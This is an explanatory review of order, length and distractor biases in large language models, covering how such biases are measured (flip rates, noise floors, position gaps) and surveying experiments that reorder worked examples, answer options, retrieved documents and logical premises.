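# Cognitive biases in large language models: order, length and distraction effects

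## What a reasoning bias in a language model is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. People use such models to answer questions, search through documents and grade written work. A reasoning bias is a systematic change in a model's answers caused by a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the question. Researchers have studied three such features extensively: the order in which information appears, the length of an answer the model is judging, and irrelevant text in the prompt (the input the model receives).

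A tester asks a model which metal is liquid at room temperature, with the options (A) iron, (B) mercury, (C) copper and (D) tin. The tester can then ask again with the options rearranged so that mercury is (D), or keep the original order and add a sentence about the chemistry teacher's bicycle. The tester can also ask the model to pick the better of two finished answers, a short one that names mercury and a padded one that restates the question for sixty words before naming mercury. Mercury is correct in every version, and the padding is no reason to prefer the longer answer.

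An *order effect* is a change in a model's answer caused only by rearranging information whose order should not matter. If the changes consistently favour a certain place in the input, such as first or last, the model has a *position bias*. *Primacy* is the greater influence of the earliest items, and *recency* is the greater influence of the latest. A *distractor* is added material that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as the teacher's bicycle. *Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers beyond what their content justifies. A *flip* is any change of answer or verdict on the same item after an irrelevant change to the input.

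*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested order, length and distraction effects on 16 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model compared pairs of answers under the aliases System Star and System Square, and one of the distractors was a remark that System Star likes to eat oranges and apples. *DERELAB* (2026), a computer-generated test of logical reasoning, uses subtler distractors. It first establishes that a block is on the table and then adds that the block is red, which should not affect the answer. Its harder "trap" versions add irrelevant facts that share vocabulary with the relevant ones.

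### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a raw score, the *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the software takes the most probable token. In multiple-choice tests, researchers with access to the probabilities often skip the writing altogether and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token.

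A constant bias changes a model's answer only when the options' logits are close. Suppose the content of the options puts B ahead of A by 0.3 logits, but the model also has a constant bias of 0.5 logits towards the letter A. The model chooses A. If the content put B ahead by 3 logits, the model would choose B despite the same bias.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around *attention*, an operation that combines information from different tokens using weights computed from the input. In most of them, a *causal mask* limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. In a list of four options, the internal representation of the first option therefore contains nothing about the other three, while that of the fourth can include information about all four. Reordering the options changes the computation, and the design does not guarantee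 the same result.

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the answer can draw on that reasoning as well as on the question. Developers train a *thinking model* to write a long chain of thought.

Length bias has more to do with how models are scored. A *reward model* learns from preference data, typically pairs of answers labelled with the one a person preferred, and outputs a score for any new answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model that rewards length will therefore push the second model towards longer answers. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually because human graders would cost too much. Judges can show all three effects at once, since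 they receive several texts that appear in some order and differ in length, along with whatever else is in the prompt.

### The common test

In nearly every experiment on these effects, researchers hold the content fixed, change one irrelevant feature and compare the answers. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each item to a model twice, with and without the suspected trigger, and defined bias as the difference between the two responses. When they applied this method to pairs of texts, the model's choice depended on presentation order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

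Such tests measure a model against the ideal of *permutation invariance*. In its strict form, the model gives the same answer to a question under every ordering of the accompanying options or documents. A weaker form requires only the same average performance under every ordering, and a model can meet it while falling well short of the strict form. In an invented example, a model answers ten questions three times, first with the options in their original order, then with the order reversed, and then in the original order again with nothing changed.

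| Run | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |
| Reversed order | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Original order, rerun | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |

Accuracy is 70% every time, so the model is invariant by the weaker standard. But reversing the options turned three right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, so the outcome changed on six of the ten questions while the average stayed the same. The *flip rate*, the share of items whose answer changes, is therefore at least 60%. It could be higher, because a switch from one wrong option to another is also a flip and the table doesn't show those. A strong preference for the first option can produce this pattern if the right answers are spread evenly across the positions,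 since the preference helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Putting the correct option in the same position for every question in a test can reveal such a preference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did this for each position from (A) to (D) in turn, then subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 56.9 percentage points when it answered directly, after seeing five worked examples. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 2.2 points in the same condition. This measure detects only preferences that run in a consistent direction across questions. It also cannot fall below zero, so chance variation alone will usually produce a small gap.

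The last row of the table is included because a model can give different answers to the same input. Two answers changed between identical runs, so the *noise floor*, the share of answers that change when the same input is run again, is 20%. About 40 points of the 60% flip rate are therefore above the noise floor.

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the noise floor. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, all through one cloud platform, and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Its ranking of the ten competing models hardly changed, and the set of top models was the same in all ten runs, so the ranking alone would have made the judge look stable. Other measures cover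 the instability of each item, or the worst-affected part of the results, rather than the average.

How much the noise floor matters becomes clear when two models have different ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed a scoring scale, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", and converted the scores back for comparison. (The irrelevant change here is the numbering, but the arithmetic is the same for order.) They defined the excess as

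excess = agreement between identical runs − agreement after the change

When grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time on identical reruns and 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%, a drop of about 4 points. The reversal therefore affected Gemma more, even though the two models had similar agreement after it.

Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same pairs of answers 50 times, and the average flip rate was 13.6%. The order of the answers was randomised, so this number mixes noise with order effects and cannot serve as a noise floor. The paper also uses a different definition of flip rate, the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict. If 43 of 50 runs favour one answer and 7 the other, that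 flip rate is 14%, but two runs picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

A judge with a low noise floor can still be biased. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would repeat itself perfectly. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of model judges, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability (0.992 out of 1) but was also among the judges with the strongest position bias. A flip also doesn't show which of the two answers was correct, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) acknowledges about its own flip rate. That paper also counts flips in each direction separately, which is useful because equal numbers point to general instability, while a surplus in one direction is what "bias" should mean.

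### Label or position

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, D is also the last option, so a model that picks D too often may have either a position bias or a *label bias*, a preference for the label regardless of its position or content. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions from scientific papers, chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. Shuffling the option texts under fixed letters and taking a majority vote reduced the problem, but this method counters both biases at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. The position gaps that Li and colleagues measured could also reflect either bias, because their letters always ran from A to D.

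To tell a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list, a tester has to break the link between the two. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several sizes of Llama. They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in a separate test they removed the letters and had the model choose the option's text. To measure bias, they calculated how often the model was right when the correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of those four percentages. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. If the model mainly preferred certain places, the figure should have fallen with shuffled letters and stayed high without letters. The opposite happened, which suggests that the letters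 were the main cause.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. Without the letters, the model writes out a whole option (or, for the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of whole options), and some of the drop may come from this change in how it responds. Some models, such as Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a clear position bias after the letters were removed. Labels can also reduce position bias when models write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that removing the letters in that task made models put the correct answer first more often.

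### When a feature is truly irrelevant

All of these measures depend on someone's judgment that the changed feature should not matter. Sometimes it does matter. Shuffling the steps of a recipe changes the recipe, and an option that reads "both of the above" means something else at the top of the list. Search engines rank results by estimated relevance, so a model that favours the first document may be using real information, and this is a bias only when the order is arbitrary. Even a distractor can be a less clear case than it seems, because people rarely mention things for no reason and a reader can sensibly look for a use for every sentence in a question.

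Length is the hardest case. Koo and colleagues assumed that an unbiased judge would prefer the longer answer half of the time. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, built their score on the same assumption:

length score = (share of comparisons in which the longer answer wins) − 0.5

GPT-3.5 scored 0.096 and GPT-4 scored 0.031, which means they picked the longer answer about 60% and 53% of the time. But longer answers often contain more, such as an extra reason or a needed caveat. If the longer answer was better in 60% of those pairs, GPT-3.5 had no length bias. The score doesn't distinguish between choosing an answer for its length and choosing it for its quality. Doing so requires either an experiment that adds length without adding content or a separate measure of quality.

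The effect of an input's length can also be hard to separate from the effect of its content. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a medical case contained enough information to settle a question. The researchers lengthened some cases with one relevant fact and others with the same amount of irrelevant text, neither of which changed the correct judgement. Without reasoning, all five models were more likely to call a case settled when it had the extra fact and less likely to when it had the irrelevant text. A general preference for longer cases would have shifted both judgements in the same direction. Testing only one condition could have led the researchers to wrongly blame length or rule it out.

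### The dispute over the word "cognitive"

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "cognitive bias" in 1972 to describe systematic ways in which human judgement departs from rational standards. Researchers began applying the idea and its experiments to language models once the models were good enough to take the tests. In an early study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the largest GPT-3 model twelve classic problems from psychology. It solved six, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make.

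One of the twelve was the Wason card task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, where most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. This order effect is evidence against reading the first, correct answer as a sign of human-like or better than human reasoning. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training text had included the famous problems or similar ones.

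Researchers have since borrowed from psychology on a much larger scale. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases from the psychological literature and found answers consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran experiments from psychology and economics on prominent model families. There is a reasonable case for this borrowing, because models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of judgement, and because psychologists have spent decades designing paired questions that isolate one influence at a time.

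The objection is that the tests carry assumptions about people. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, a tutorial by computer scientists and a cognitive psychologist, warn that studies of models often adopt a particular kind of experimental setup that has implications for human performance. They add that such studies often confuse effects with biases and overlook that an effect may be useful, as with the model that leans towards the first search result. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, develop the first point furthest. They argue that a psychological test is calibrated on a certain human population, and its score need not mean the same thing elsewhere. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. However, they are criticising personality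 and intelligence tests, whose scores stand for a hidden trait. A flip rate only compares a model with itself, so its meaning does not depend on psychology.

The models' errors also give some support to the sceptics. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers who gave cognitive tests to seven models found that most wrong answers came from inconsistent logic or miscalculation rather than human-like biases. Huang and colleagues keep the term "cognitive bias" for behaviour that resembles the human kind but make no claim about minds. This middle position seems right for order, length and distraction effects.

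The word "bias" can mislead about causes and remedies. People have no causal mask, so a model and a person may both favour the first item for unrelated reasons, and what helps one may not help the other. Sumita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two remedies that other researchers had developed for human crowdworkers. Reminding the models to beware of the bias helped. Asking for the answer that most people would give had little effect overall, but it raised GPT-3.5's score for following a supposed majority from 0.524 to 0.955.

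## Experiments that reorder options, documents, premises and examples

Order effects are easiest to measure in tasks with a known right answer, because researchers can check whether reordering lowers accuracy. They have reordered the worked examples that precede a question, the options of a multiple-choice question, documents that contain the answer, and the premises of a reasoning problem. Some of the earliest experiments found very large effects. Later models usually do better, but the improvement is uneven, and some of the most reassuring results come from easy tests.

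### Worked examples

A prompt can show a model what to do by example, such as by giving it four film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth to label. The order of the first four should make no difference. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-3 on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each set. For the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Using as many as 16 examples didn't reliably help.

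Recency explains a good part of this. When two positive examples came first and two negative ones last, the model strongly favoured "negative". With three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive. The model also favoured whichever answer appeared most often in the examples (majority-label bias), but recency outweighed this here. Each bias mostly shifted all the predictions in one direction. For one prompt, raising the cut-off for calling a review positive from a probability of 50% to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%, so the model could still tell good reviews from bad ones.

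In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that an order of prompt examples that works well for one model may not work well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The larger GPT-3 was less sensitive to order on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the smaller version and 0.6 for the larger, but the larger version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

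Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano. They tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders, compared with 2.3 points when they swapped in different examples. With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a typical gap of about 6 points between the best and the worst. The gap in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was 39 points, but that was an extreme case among many. GPT-5-nano had a standard deviation of 2.3 points and the older Qwen2.5-7B only 1.2, so a newer model isn't necessarily steadier. These figures include any noise floor each model has.

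Good orders don't carry over between tasks either. In *Order Matters*, the best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another set. Recency bias also appears in models that read images. *SMMILE* (2025), a test built from medical images and questions, used 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. The models' performance depended on whether such an example came last.

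### Answer options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a simple example of a model following an option's position or letter. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off: (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar or (D) electrical. It correctly answered A. The researchers then rotated the options so that heat stood at B, C and D in turn. The model still answered A each time, which now meant electrical, solar and light respectively. Heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in these three versions. In the first two, the wrong answer scored only about 0.24 logits higher than heat.

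The first well-known measurements on stronger models look much more alarming. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders ranged from 13 to 53 percentage points for GPT-4 and from 43 to 74 for InstructGPT. GPT-4's gap was largest on abstract algebra, where its ordinary accuracy was 57%, compared with 80% for the best order and 27% for the worst.

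However, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the best and worst order separately for each question, knowing the right answer. A question counts towards the best score if the model gets it right in any of the orders tried, and towards the worst score only if the model gets it right in all of them. The gap between the scores is therefore the share of questions whose outcome changed at least once, which is more like a flip rate than a difference between two exam results. Ordinary shuffling of a test would not move GPT-4's score by 53 points. Trying more orders also gives random variation more chances to change an answer.

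Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. One affected question asked what items in shops are even when they are on sale, and the leading candidates were "overpriced" and "expensive". InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, and the gaps between orderings were larger on tests where the models made more errors. Putting the two leading options first and last tended to increase the bias, while putting them next to each other tended to reduce it. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the affected questions, though they would need to be compared with the unaffected questions to show how much this figure means.

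Results from weaker models fit this explanation, since a model that can't tell the options apart has little besides their order and labels to choose by. *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models* (Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) moved the correct answer through every position in ARC, a set of school science questions. It tested models from the FLOR, BLOOM and Mistral families and found primacy but no recency. The 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM got 28% of the easier four-option questions right, barely above chance, and its preference for the first option had an effect size of 1.15 on a scale where 0.5 is large. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions got 66% right, with an effect size of 0.15. The instruction-trained Mistral 7B got 88% right, with an effect size of 0.04.

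The order of the wrong options can also affect a model's answers. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the correct answer at D and swapped only the options at A and B. The swap changed the models' answers, more so for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for GPT-4. A bias towards or against D can't explain this, because the correct answer was at D both before and after the swap.

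Some newer studies report that reordering options has little effect, but how much this shows depends on their method. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) reshuffled the options of medical questions once and found that average accuracy changed by less than one point for every model. Many individual answers can flip without changing the average, as the invented ten-question example in the previous section showed. Placing the right answer at each position in turn is a better test of whether a model consistently prefers one position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with 400 legal questions and three models that saw only the options, without the question. Averaging over the four positions changed the models' scores by at most 2.2 points. The models were recognising something in the content of the correct options, which shuffling does not change.

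### Recent models on multiple-choice questions

Li and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison, fixing the correct option at A, B, C or D across all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In English, each model answered both directly and with a chain of thought, in each case with and without five worked examples. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, they used 1,425 translated questions per language and asked for a chain of thought without examples. No model was in thinking mode for these results. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions.

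| Model | English, direct | English, direct, five examples | English, chain of thought | English, chain of thought, five examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
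| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 56.9 points between having every correct answer at A and having every one at B is partly due to the prompt, which contained five examples with direct answers. Without them, the gap was 15.3 points. The same examples also widened the gap for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suspect that the letters of the correct answers in the examples were unevenly distributed, which would make this a later instance of the majority-label bias found in GPT-3.

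A chain of thought reduced the gap for most models. For example, Qwen3-235B's gap fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. GPT-5.2 was an exception: its largest English gap (8.1 points) came with a chain of thought and five examples, the condition in which most other models did best.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale also reduces position bias. The smallest model was more biased than the rest, but the evidence for an effect of scale among the larger models is weaker. Averaged over the four English conditions, the gap was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.8 for Qwen3-32B, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2, so in English scale brought no further reduction beyond 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B did worse than Qwen3-32B despite its similar size, perhaps because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

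The Chinese results fit the claim about scale even less well. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points, slightly more than Qwen3-1.7B and eight times as much as Qwen3-32B. With 1,425 questions, chance might produce a gap of a point or two, but nothing close to 20. Averaged over the four languages other than English, GPT-5.2 had the same gap as Qwen3-8B (9.2 points). DeepSeek-V4 had the smallest average, 2.6 points, so a very large model can be steady across languages, though its size doesn't guarantee it. Training on more text in a language may help, but we can't tell from the table. Qwen3-32B had one of the smallest gaps in Chinese but the largest of all in Arabic.

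All of these gaps mix label bias with position bias, because the options were always labelled A to D in order. Test designers can still use them to see how much a model's score depends on where the correct answers are placed.

### Retrieved documents

Many applications search a collection for relevant documents and put them in the prompt for the model to use, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether it matters where the useful document stands. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. To this they added 9, 19 or 29 distractor passages, which a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question but which didn't contain the answer. They then moved the useful passage and left the rest in order. These are the accuracies with 20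 passages, in percent:

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the U-shaped curve that made the paper famous, with high accuracy when the useful passage was near the beginning or end and lower accuracy when it was in the middle. It answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, and slightly fewer with 20 passages when the useful one was in tenth place. The curve was much less pronounced in the other models. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points, and LongChat's was mainly higher when the useful passage was near the beginning. Liu and colleagues also gave 500 of the questions to GPT-4, which was more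 accurate but still had a U-shaped curve.

Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, to check whether the models were treating the passages as ranked search results. Accuracy fell slightly when the useful passage came first and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U-shape remained. They also tried random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which made the useful passage easier to spot. Accuracy rose but still depended on position.

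A second task removed the meaning of the text altogether. The models received up to 300 pairs of random character strings and had to return the partner of a given string. GPT-3.5 Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle, while Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect everywhere. A weak middle is therefore not inevitable in a language model, even in one from 2023. Size and training both seemed to affect the curve's shape. With Llama 2 on the passages task, the 7-billion-parameter models favoured only the end, while the 13- and 70-billion models favoured both ends. (Mathematical accounts of why a U-shape might arise come later.)

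The U-shape is not a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) placed the answer at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better when the answer was in the middle than at the start. *BERAG* (2026) used 20 documents with 256 questions about images. Qwen2-VL was weak when the right document was in fifth to twelfth place, but its successor Qwen3-VL, which was more accurate overall, strongly favoured the first four places. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B was initially weak on facts 30% to 80% of the way through an input, and further training on long texts reduced the problem.

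Training can also teach a model to treat positions differently. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) considers training examples that list distractors in the order a search system returned them, with the most misleading first. Early documents are then more likely to be convincing but wrong, so the best strategy on the training data is to trust them less. The model would be wrong to do this on data without that ordering. Shuffling the distractors during training removes the pattern.

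Li and colleagues tested the same eight models on documents as on multiple-choice questions. They put the useful document in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth place among 20, with 500 questions in each of four languages (Japanese was not included). The gaps between the best and worst places, in percentage points, were much smaller than in the multiple-choice test:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
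|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did somewhat better with the useful document at the beginning or end, but many of these gaps are close to what chance would produce. If 10% of answers changed between right and wrong from one position to another, with no consistent direction, a test with 500 questions and five positions would still show an average gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst positions. The English gaps for all models from Qwen3-30B upwards are about that size.

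Some of the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo's 22 points to GPT-5.2's 2.1 is surely real, but the comparison doesn't show that the problem is almost gone, because the two tests used different distractors. Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues' main test used passages chosen for their relevance to the question. Random passages are easier to dismiss, and an application that uses search will supply relevant ones.

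### Premises of a problem

"If A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" together imply C, whatever order they come in. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built problems from 4 to 12 such rules, using invented words ("If fum, then wozz") so that general knowledge wouldn't help. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the written proof was valid. They described each order by its Kendall tau, a measure of how closely it follows the order in which a proof needs the rules:

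τ = (pairs of rules in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / (all pairs)

If the proof uses rules 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the prompt lists them as 2, 1, 3, 4, five pairs are in proof order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means exactly the proof's order, and −1 means exactly the reverse. The accuracies for proofs with 12 rules and no irrelevant ones, in percent, were:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
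|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them, but they differed on the other orders. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, got steadily worse as the order moved away from the proof's. GPT-4 Turbo did better with the rules in exact reverse order than with a mild shuffle, perhaps because it could work backwards from the conclusion.

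The most common error was usually to invent a fact that the problem didn't state and the model hadn't proved. GPT-4 Turbo did this in 1.5% of problems when the rules were listed in proof order and in 10% to 12.5% when they weren't. Chen and colleagues think that models tend to apply rules in the order listed, and sometimes make up a missing fact to keep going when the next rule isn't yet usable. The order changes how hard the written reasoning is, because a model has to search back and forth for the rule it needs. This mechanism is different from a preference for the first option in a list.

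The same paper reordered sentences in 220 primary-school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because a program tried different orders until it found one that made a model fail. The people rewriting the problems could use that order if it left the correct answer unchanged.

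Some of the reordered problems are also awkward for people. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, gets home, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The text then says that he lost 10 bills while getting home. The loss happened before the spending, so the answer is 240 bills, but a model subtracted 10 at the end and got 290. A careful reader can work this out, but the order of sentences in a story normally carries information. The logic problems are better evidence because the order of their statements carries no information.

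Later studies have found that reordering premises can raise or lower accuracy. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a generalisation ("birds fly") with a specific fact ("Tweety is a bird"). On one type of argument, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used questions designed to provoke common human mistakes. Reversing the premises significantly reduced those mistakes in most of the models, much as it often does in people. The most natural order of premises is therefore not always best for accuracy.

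Wording can interfere with measurements of order effects. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models chains of comparisons, then shuffled the premises and reworded some of them, such as by turning "A is before B" into "B is after A". The researchers compared two versions with identical premise orders and the same number of reworded premises. In one version the reworded premises came from the end of the chain, and in the other they were scattered along it. GPT-5's accuracy was 90.5% in the first and 82.8% in the second. Researchers who changed order and wording together could have mistakenly attributed a loss of this size to order.

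A model can also represent the order of its input internally and still answer correctly. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters simple problems, such as finding G(F(3)) from a list of values, in 50 different orders. The more accurate models had internal representations that distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations from 0.62 to 0.86 across three settings. In the hardest setting, the correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao accounted for model size. The evidence is only correlational, but it weighs against the assumption that a model must discard the order to reason well.

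### Thinking models

Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias", but they ran only two models in thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even with an ordinary chain of thought, so thinking had little unevenness left to reduce, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, but it was run without thinking mode, so this result isn't evidence for or against the claim.

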